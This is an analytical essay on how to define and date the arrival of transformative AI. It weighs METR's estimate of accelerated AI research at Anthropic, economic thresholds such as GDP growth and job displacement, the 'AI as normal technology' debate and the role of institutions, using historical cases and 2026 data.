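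Records of completed work avoid both problems, but output can grow faster than productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that an eightfold increase still implies an uplift of more than 2x for researchers under standard economic assumptions. The argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

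Kokotajlo's 2x is thus a judgement about where the true figure lies between the results of a trial that missed the most enthusiastic users and a survey of people who build the product. With his other inputs, the simple model is useful mainly for showing how much its result depends on that judgement.

### METR's study of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure whether AI is improving faster, and then ask why. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to data outsiders rarely see. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the work lasted eleven weeks and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of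 the company's models.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The score of Anthropic's best models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as in the period from March 2024 to that date.

| Analysis | Speed since October 2025 relative to before |
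|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. The Anthropic-only analysis may have understated the company's earlier scores and so exaggerated the change, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. A single jump no longer fits the data once the internal models are included.

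METR then guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 of the old rate and AI accounts for 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even if the 80% is exactly right, that figure could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.4, given the confidence interval for the overall speed. If AI caused only half the acceleration, the central figure would be 1.45.

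The interviews suggest how AI might have this effect. One researcher told METR that some ideas used to take a day or two just to program and start running, and that with AI he was willing to try more of them. Others gave AI agents ten ideas at once to implement and test. METR found that AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers reported "signs of life". The acceleration so far has come from people and AI working together, so it differs from Good's explosion.

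Outsiders can check the change in benchmark scores but not most of the evidence about its cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic withheld METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Halfway through the study, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

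Without that evidence, readers have to weigh METR's judgement against other explanations. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as others. But the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, so they don't easily explain a further change in October 2025. In May 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that recent gains might reflect an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause at Anthropic, but the evidence for this is redacted.

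### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI makes overall progress twice as fast, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.)

Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capability to advance at twice the pace. Finding better algorithms takes both research labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computing power for experiments grows as before, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, Cotra puts the uplift in labour at between four and nine times.

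Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. She thinks that after several months researchers may need an uplift of about 10x, as if every researcher at Anthropic had ten days for each calendar day. In informal reports, staff put the figure at about 12x.

People judge their own speed poorly, so the agreement between 10x and 12x is less reassuring than it looks. In the spring, Redwood Research's article had rated even 4x very unlikely. Either AI became far more useful to researchers within a few months, or METR's estimate is too high, or labour matters more to research than Cotra assumed. If labour mattered more than experiments, a smaller uplift would be enough.

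Anthropic has made the speed of research a threshold in its safety policy. According to Cotra, reaching it requires the company to observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI has to be a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

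METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed it. In an investor filing that November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the condition.

The disagreement is partly about wording. An overall doubling of speed would meet the condition if AI only had to be a plausible cause, but not if AI had to account for the whole doubling, since by METR's figures AI accounts for a factor of only 1.7. The result also depends on the baseline, because a company can compare itself with a slow period or a fast one. The company that has to act on the threshold also controls most of the evidence, a weakness shared by the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft.

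### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier throughout 2026. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland still gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would not arrive before October 2070.

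METR's study caused a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group now gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In its most aggressive August forecast, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was less than 4%.

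The November update compares several ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
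| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent. They all use data from or about Anthropic, and several depend on METR's estimate, so an error in that estimate would shift those dates in the same direction. The full model gives the earliest date partly because it lets automation speed up further progress. Its date moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

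The group's comparison with its own *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, also changed abruptly. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August the group put it at 70–90%. But the scenario reaches a 1.7-fold speed-up only in about April 2027, so by METR's figures reality was five months ahead of it. Both results can be true, because the earlier comparisons averaged many measures, including benchmarks and revenue, while the new one uses only AI's effect on the pace of progress. The contrast is still a reason to wonder whether 1.7 is too high.

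### Scores and research ability

The speed of research is hard to observe directly, so METR measured it by how fast benchmark scores rose. A threshold based on research speed therefore has the same problems as the benchmarks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and that the result may not apply to more complicated work. METR also warns that Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on more and more of the tests, which leaves fewer questions to distinguish one model from the next.

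Developers may just have become better at producing the abilities that raise test scores. If so, the index could rise at twice its old rate while the ability to do original research improved much more slowly. METR's finding that models were poor at designing useful new evaluations fits this explanation. Halstead cites preliminary evidence against it, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research ideas would work. But those tests also used questions whose answers the testers could check.

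However, AI can speed up research without good judgement, as long as people supply it. An agent that reliably runs ten experiments overnight is valuable to a scientist who knows which ten to run. Poor judgement would matter more later, because a superhuman AI researcher has to choose the experiments itself. So the present acceleration is better evidence that AI is a powerful research tool than that it will soon replace researchers. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too.

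### Fast research and slow social change

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, and a company could double the speed of its AI research without changing society much. It might keep its best models for internal use, or lack the chips to meet demand. Even with access, customers would need time to find uses for the models, and some of the most important uses, such as developing new medicines, depend on trials that take years.

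The start of rapid AI research is a doubtful way to date the transition, but it could be a useful warning. Eth and Davidson argue that a software explosion could happen faster than society can prepare for it, and that rules based on computing power would quickly go out of date because the dangerous improvements would need no new chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that larger jumps between models would give people less chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful ones. Slow adoption would not remove these risks if a few people inside one company could use the new models immediately.

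The warning can come late, though. Anthropic's pace seems to have changed in October 2025, but METR did not publish its estimate until November 2026, after 11 weeks of privileged access. In the AI Futures Project's fastest projection, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive three months later.

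## Should the threshold be read from changes in the economy?

Because "transformative" refers to AI's effect on society, the most direct test is to look for that effect. Economists already measure who works, what they earn and how fast output grows, and no AI company can easily manipulate those figures. Several researchers and executives have therefore defined the threshold by AI's effect on work or growth. The main weakness of these definitions is that a new technology can take decades to show up in economic statistics.

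### Half of all work

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) defines transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing people in at least 50% of economically useful work. One general system could do this, or thousands of specialised ones together.

A survey at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 received 164 complete answers. It avoided terms such as AGI and asked about "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people were then paid to do. Respondents estimated when AI systems would collectively be able to do each share of these tasks at least as well as a typical person. The table converts the median answers into years.

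| Share of human tasks | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2023 | 2028 | 2047 |
| 90% | 2028 | 2043 | 2068 |
| 99% | 2043 | 2068 | 2117 |

The median respondent also thought that AI could already do 21.5% of human tasks in 2018.

Respondents were asked when AI *could* do the tasks, but the survey's stricter definition requires AI to have replaced the people who do them. The law might still require a radiologist to sign each report years after software can read scans equally well. Half of all distinct tasks may also be much more or much less than half of all work, because some tasks occupy millions of people and others only a few.

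Machines have replaced people in most work before. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, and fewer than 2% do now, but workers moved to other jobs. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that as AI makes some tasks cheap, people will similarly move to tasks it can't yet do. A definition based on shares of work therefore needs a base year, as Karnofsky's has.

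### Growth of 10% or 30%

Other definitions use gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. According to a 2025 report cited by METR, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, would recognise AGI by 10% growth in world GDP. Tom Davidson used a higher threshold in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, where he called growth "explosive" at about 30% a year, ten times the recent rate.

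If output grows at a yearly rate *g*, the time it takes to double is

Years to double = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

Small differences in the rate become very large over a working life.

| Yearly growth | Years to double | Output after 10 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 times as large | 2.4 times as large |
| 10% | 7 | 2.6 times as large | 17 times as large |
| 30% | 2.6 | 14 times as large | 2,600 times as large |

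Davidson's case for taking 30% seriously starts from a feedback loop in economic history. More output once meant more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. The loop weakened when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a growing economy could build more AI systems, which would find more ideas.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will produce even 10% growth. AI Snake Oil argues that progress in the slowest sectors will limit growth in the whole economy, and that AI's effects will be uneven. Making scientific findings easier to produce may add little, for example, if something else is holding science back. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, describes much faster growth, even though in it the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report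 that the scenario involves "economic growth roughly doubling every year". Growth would pass 30% within about four years whether that phrase refers to the size of the economy or to its growth rate.

The industrial revolution would fail both growth tests. According to AI Snake Oil, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and the period was remarkable because that growth lasted for decades. World growth of 10% for several years would be very good evidence of a transformation, but a transformation could be under way without it.

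Definitions based on work and on growth can also give different answers. Suppose AI takes over half of all work at almost no cost, the economy still needs both halves in the same proportion, and all displaced workers move into the other half. Output can then at most double. If doubling takes ten years, it adds about 7 percentage points to yearly growth, which together with ordinary growth of 3% just reaches Nadella's figure. If it takes 40 years, it adds less than 2 points, so the same technology could meet the work definition in both cases but the growth definition only in the first.

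Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, make a similar distinction. They expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, but say its contribution to growth depends on how quickly the economy reaches that level. They also classify it, along with the microscope, as an invention that could help people make further discoveries. But they note that revolutionary technologies have usually taken a long time to become part of the economy.

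### Electricity in factories

The standard example of this delay is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1990 in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In a typical steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners arranged the machines around the shafts, often on several floors, and the whole system had to turn even when only a few machines were in use.

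Many factory owners who adopted electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little about how people worked. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put machines in the order in which materials moved through the factory, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this often meant building a new factory, and an owner whose old one still made money had good reason to wait.

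*New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's research, reports that in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors provided less than 5% of mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Factory electrification took about 40 years to become widespread. Productivity growth in manufacturing then accelerated by about five percentage points in the decade from 1919 to 1929. Someone judging electricity by the productivity figures of 1900 would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

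The forty-year delay doesn't apply to every technology. An article published by the IMF (2025) calls the productivity gains from information technology historically unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early effects of steam, and suggests that societies have become better at using new technologies. Adopting AI also takes less new equipment than adopting electricity did, since most offices already have computers and internet access. But the slowest part of electrification was redesigning factories around electric motors, and companies may have to redesign their work around AI too.

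### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, builds a general account of AI on this kind of history and predicts that transformative economic and social effects will take decades. By "normal", a term they also apply to electricity and the internet, they mean that AI will affect society through the same stages as earlier technologies, and that each stage has its own speed limit. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*.

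| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and capabilities | Large language models | Costs, computing power, a shortage of real-world data |
| Innovation | Developers turn capabilities into products | An AI code editor | Making a product useful and reliable |
| Adoption | People and companies start to use the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning new habits and skills |
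| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms change to suit the technology | Extreme personalisation | Decisions that many people have to make together |

The stages also depend on one another, because developers often need experience from real use before they can improve a product. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay by Steve Newman, contrasts AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars took about 20 years to develop, because engineers had to test each version on real roads. In medicine, a company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

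Narayanan and Kapoor also separate deployment from diffusion. A company can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they may not use it for anything important. In September 2025 their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reported that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its reasoning models on any given day, nearly a year after the models' release. A survey of American doctors found that most used AI, but this figure included those using software to transcribe notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year before.

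The original essay made the same point about work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The study behind these figures assumed that AI makes an hour of work with it about 25% more productive, and estimated that labour productivity rose by between 0.125% and 0.875%. The estimated gain was small despite wide adoption largely because people used AI for so little of their working time, which a better model would not change by itself.

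### AGI as a milestone

If this account is right, no capability milestone can bring sudden economic change. AI Snake Oil contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. Everyone could see when the bomb worked, and it affected the world almost immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI. In their view, no particular level of capability has special significance, and the economic effects of any level depend on later inventions, products and reforms.

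They apply this to OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They think the definition describes the state of the world rather than a property of a system, so testing for AGI in a laboratory is a category error. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. People could therefore tell that a system was AGI only after its use had spread. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

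This is a good reason not to date the transition from the release of a model, but a weaker reason to ignore capability thresholds. Narayanan and Kapoor don't ignore them. Their newsletter describes a plan to detect when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields, and treats such capabilities as necessary, though not always sufficient, for a large effect. Reaching a capability threshold can therefore be a useful warning that a large effect may follow, but it doesn't show that one has occurred.

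### Is AI more like a motor or a worker?

The best replies question the comparison with electricity. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories because electric motors could not adapt to them, but Second Thoughts suggests that AI may be flexible enough to adapt to an existing job. An AI that could read a company's documents, attend its meetings and ask colleagues questions might need no more reorganisation than a new employee does. Newman adds that companies that ignore the usual obstacles could outcompete cautious ones, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws.

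theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will be able to do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. If it can, displaced workers will have no other tasks to move to. The essay also proposes a way to fill the remaining gaps: developers can pay people to record themselves doing a task and train the next model on the recordings.

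This answers the claim that people will always find new work, but it doesn't remove the delays. Even a perfect artificial doctor would need permission to treat patients. Much knowledge inside companies is also tacit, and recordings may not capture it. The electrical analogy partly applies even to AI companies that start from nothing, because new factories could use individual motors from the beginning but still needed time to take business from old ones. How fast AI spreads may depend largely on how fast new companies can replace those that don't adapt, which differs greatly between software and hospitals.

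The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to the assumption that capabilities will grow slowly enough for these limits to matter. The project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to make the supposed limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects instead that gradual effects don't prove AI is continuous with earlier technologies, because an unprecedented technology might also spread gradually at first.

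The two camps set out their disagreement together in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in November 2025. One side expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while the other expects gradual growth. A few more years of ordinary growth would fit both accounts, so economic statistics may not settle the disagreement until late.

### What changed in 2026

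*AI as Normal Technology* has kept its main conclusion but now gives more attention to the possibility that AI will improve itself. The original essay said little about this. The September 2025 newsletter attributed the omission to a belief that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, though a footnote admitted that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened.

Narayanan (2026) made this exception part of the main claim in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference. He called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. He still thought that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, but he expected future jobs to be radically different.

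Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan founded a research organisation in November that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they also expect the pace at which people and organisations change to limit the effects. So far they doubt that AI can do open-ended research. In their first test, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written.

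In the keynote, Narayanan also described AI as transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution". That is close to Karnofsky's definition, so the most prominent critics of AGI as a milestone are not sceptics about transformative AI. They disagree with the AI Futures Project mainly about how long the change will take and whether people will remain in control of it.

### The economic evidence in 2026

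The first clear effects on employment may be among young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, the Banque de France (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but detected no fall in total headcount. Both results fit with companies adopting AI cautiously, keeping their staff but hiring fewer beginners.

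Canadian evidence makes it harder to attribute the whole decline to AI. Head Topics (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence of AI substantially reducing hiring, and that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak market for new workers could explain part of the pattern elsewhere too. Even if AI caused the entire American gap, the change would affect only one age group in some occupations, which is far short of replacing people in half of all work.

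Spending on AI has changed much faster than employment. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Even so, that is $68 billion a year, less than 0.1% of world output. Revenue understates AI's value because customers expect to gain more than they pay, and Anthropic is only one company. Still, Davidson valued automating the first 20% of cognitive tasks at $10 trillion a year, almost 150 times Anthropic's annual revenue at that rate. Anthropic would reach $10 trillion in a little over three years if its revenue kept growing at the latest rate of 47% a quarter, but growth was 144% the quarter before and may keep slowing.

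In science, a large gain for individuals can become a smaller one for the whole system. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would allow about 20% more work. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. AI had made some stages of research easier, and the bottleneck had moved to later ones, such as testing and checking. These are the scientists' own estimates, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI had made them faster. Still, the growing backlog is what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

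Growth in the whole economy gives the clearest answer. In October 2025 the IMF forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1% in 2026. The forecast predates most of that year's advances in AI, but growth would have to be more than three times as high to meet Nadella's definition and almost ten times as high to meet Davidson's. The evidence on jobs doesn't meet Gruetzemacher and colleagues' definition either. AI may be closer to meeting the easier test in their survey, doing half of the tasks of 2018, but nobody has measured that share.

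### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a Metric for Timelines and Takeoff Speeds* (2020) that by the time growth rises, it may be too late to do much about the causes. People who want to reduce the risks of AI need to know how long they have left to act, so the important date for them is the "point of no return", after which they can no longer do much to change the outcome. GDP will not necessarily accelerate before then.

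AI could have transformative effects before economic statistics showed any change. A company might lose control of a very capable system that it had used only for its own research. Or a government might use AI for surveillance and make itself almost impossible to remove before most businesses had adopted the technology. Growth might rise later or not at all, and the statistics would have given no warning in either case.

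The industrial revolution offers a rough parallel. If its outcome was more or less settled by 1810, as Open Philanthropy suggested, anyone who wanted to change it had to act before most of the faster growth happened. Nobody calculated GDP at the time. Governments now publish growth figures every quarter, but they would still need several quarters to tell a new trend from an ordinary boom.

The point of no return is more relevant to action than GDP, but it is otherwise a poor threshold. Nobody can measure it, and people might disagree about whether it had passed even years later. It also depends on who is trying to change the outcome, since a government may still have choices after researchers and voters have lost theirs. It is mainly useful as a reason to prefer early warnings, even crude ones, to accurate figures that come late.

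Narayanan and Kapoor would also dispute that AI is likely to have such a point. In their account, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and the many steps between a capability and its effects give people many chances to intervene. AI Snake Oil calls a qualitative change in GDP growth a good proxy for fundamental economic change. That proxy could be good enough for a historian but useless to Kokotajlo, who wants to act before the change happens. The main disagreement is whether a system can do irreversible harm before it has spread through the economy. If it can, the slow diffusion of AI offers much less protection than the history of electricity suggests.

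### Transformation without a date

Others think it is a mistake to look for a single date. They see transformation as a process in which AI gradually improves, people find uses for it, and their experience helps developers improve it again. AI Snake Oil expects AI to change the world through "millions of boring little business process adaptations and policy tweaks". The transformation may have no agreed start date, just as historians have not agreed on one for the industrial revolution.

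Modest annual changes can add up to a transformation. If output per hour grows by 2% a year, it is 22% higher after a decade and 2.7 times as high after 50 years. At 4% a year, it is 48% higher after a decade and seven times as high after 50 years. Someone living through the faster growth might still notice little difference from one year to the next.

The process view fits the mixed evidence of 2026 well, but it would fit almost any other evidence too. Supporters can say that the transformation has already begun, and nothing in the next few years would clearly prove them wrong. A law or contract also cannot impose a duty that begins at an unspecified point in a process.

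Dating the change separately in each field would be more useful than setting one date for the whole economy. AI Snake Oil predicts that products able to automate most tasks will arrive at very different times in different sectors. Software could change years before medicine, where a trial may take longer than developing several generations of models. Observers could ask when AI began to produce most new code, or when the time from a drug's discovery to its approval began to fall. These dates would be easier to check, and an industry could use its own figures to prepare.

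## Do institutions decide the outcome more than capability does?

If AI's effects depend on how people use it, two societies with the same AI could end up in very different positions. Some writers conclude that institutions will matter more than the technology's power in deciding whether transformative AI turns out well. Institutions here include laws and regulators, and the ways companies, schools and rival governments organise their work and deal with one another.

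### What the claim compares

Testing whether institutions decide the outcome more than capability does takes two comparisons. The first changes the institutions while AI capability stays fixed, and the second changes the capability while the institutions stay fixed. The claim is true if the outcome changes more in the first comparison. The scores in the table are invented, and higher scores mean better outcomes.

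| | Weak institutions | Strong institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Modest AI | 1 | 3 |
| Very capable AI | −20 | 12 |

With modest AI, better institutions improve the outcome by only 2 points, while more capable AI improves it by 9 points if institutions are strong and worsens it by 21 if they are weak. With very capable AI, better institutions improve the outcome by 32 points, which is more than either effect of capability. Whether institutions decide the outcome more than capability does can therefore depend on how capable the AI is. In this example, institutions matter more because greater capability raises the stakes, although people often cite capability's effect on the stakes as an objection to the claim that institutions matter more.

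The answer also depends on how much the institutions and AI systems being compared differ. Institutions will seem to matter more if someone compares Norway with North Korea but only compares this year's best model with last year's. Capability will seem to matter more if the institutions are similar and the AI systems are very different. A fair test uses differences that could occur over the same period. In five years, AI capability may change enormously. Most institutions will change little in that time, but they already differ greatly between countries and companies.

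### Who gained from earlier technologies

The best-known historical case for the claim is *Power and Progress* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. They criticise the belief, which they call the "productivity bandwagon", that wages rise more or less automatically when technology makes workers more productive.

Higher productivity may not raise wages, because employers care about what an additional worker would produce, which can differ greatly from the average. Suppose 100 people make 1,000 coats a week, and new machines allow 20 people to make 1,200. Output per worker has risen from 10 coats to 60, but the owner may have no use for a twenty-first worker and no reason to offer higher pay. Technology that creates new tasks for people is better for wages, but workers still need enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

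Acemoglu and Johnson find many cases where workers had no such power. Better mills and ploughs raised output in medieval England, but lords and the Church took much of the gain. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from the seeds, made the American South a major exporter from the 1790s. The enslaved people who grew the cotton gained nothing, and slavery spread into new territory. British industrial workers shared in the gains mainly in the later nineteenth century, as unions won legal recognition and more men won the vote.

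The cotton gin is strong evidence that institutions determine who benefits from a technology, because no improvement to the machine would have raised the pay of enslaved people, who had no right to be paid. But the gin also made slavery more profitable, which strengthened the institution that determined how people used it. The British case is less clear, because railways and other new industries were creating jobs at about the same time as workers gained political power. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the earlier wage stagnation to population growth. So much changed within a few decades that British history alone can't show which change mattered most.

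Over a longer period, capability looks more important. In 1800 no country had a life expectancy much above 40 years, and today even very badly governed countries have life expectancies above 50. Good institutions helped to spread vaccines and clean water, but even the best government of 1800 could not distribute antibiotics, because nobody had discovered them yet.

Acemoglu and Johnson would add that institutions influence how capability develops. Governments, investors and engineers choose which technologies to develop, and the two economists want them to choose more AI that makes workers useful and less that replaces them. Some apparent effects of capability may therefore come from earlier decisions about what to build.

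### Cars and AI systems

Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, applies a similar argument to competition between countries. In *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), he argues against technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path and society has to adapt. His main example is the car.

For a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars were mostly a novelty for rich people. Then Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 to $300, and in 1916 the United States began developing highways. Petrol stations followed, along with car loans, insurance, driving licences, traffic lights and traffic laws. After the Second World War, widespread car ownership changed where Americans lived and shopped, and the demand for oil changed international politics. Xue thinks today's language models may be at the stage of early car engines.

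AI still lacks much of what Xue considers the equivalent of roads and traffic laws. Reports suggested several years ago that AI could read medical images more accurately than doctors, but it is still hard to decide who is responsible when the AI makes a mistake. Californian officials told Xue during his research trip that self-driving lorries were technically ready for long motorway journeys, but that they did not expect quick adoption because the drivers' unions were strongly opposed. Xue expects the advantage to go to countries that combine computing infrastructure with rules for data, organisations that can change and a culture of trust. He counts the Chinese public's generally positive view of AI as a strength.

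The lorries show that institutions can hold back a technology that works. Whether they made the outcome worse depends on how one weighs drivers' jobs against accidents caused by tired drivers. Xue's conclusion is also weaker than the claim that institutions decide the outcome more than capability does. He calls institutions "equally important" and thinks a country that lacks either will struggle to compete.

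If capability and effective institutions are both necessary, their effects multiply, so doubling either one doubles the benefit a country gets. Capability would then explain most of the change in benefit over a period in which it grew tenfold and institutions hardly changed, while institutions would explain most of the difference between two countries that could buy the same models.

Cars provide a test of this that Xue doesn't mention. Swedes and Americans drive broadly similar cars, but Americans are about five times as likely to die on the roads. Americans drive further, which explains part of the gap, but their death rate per kilometre is still more than twice as high. Road design, speed limits and enforcement of drink-driving laws probably explain much of the rest.

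*The Architecture Problem*, a Milken Institute essay by the founder of the Brazilian education and technology company G4, makes a bolder version of the argument. Its subtitle asserts that intelligence without redesign "produces nothing". The founder reports that G4 rebuilt its work around AI and that, over three years, revenue grew fivefold while operating expenses rose by 10%. This is weak evidence, because G4 might have grown quickly anyway and the essay doesn't compare it with a similar company that kept its old structure. The essay also contradicts its subtitle by conceding that companies get modest gains from adding AI to their existing work.

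### Three trials of AI tutors

Randomised trials can avoid some of these problems, and researchers reported three trials of AI tutors in 2026. The results were very different.

| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | Eight weeks of teacher-led use of a Gemini tutor | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* | Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools | Small gains, similar to those without an AI tutor |
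| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | Tutor access in courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

If scores follow a normal distribution, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. In Sierra Leone, this gain equalled more than a year of typical progress. A fall of 0.37 standard deviations moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

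These results suggest that how people use an AI tutor matters. The largest gain came in Sierra Leone, where teachers led the work. A more capable tutor seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between that result and the others. In Tennessee, students seldom used the tutor, so even a much better one might have changed little. Students at the university may have let the tutor do some of the thinking the course was meant to teach, although lower grades alone don't show this.

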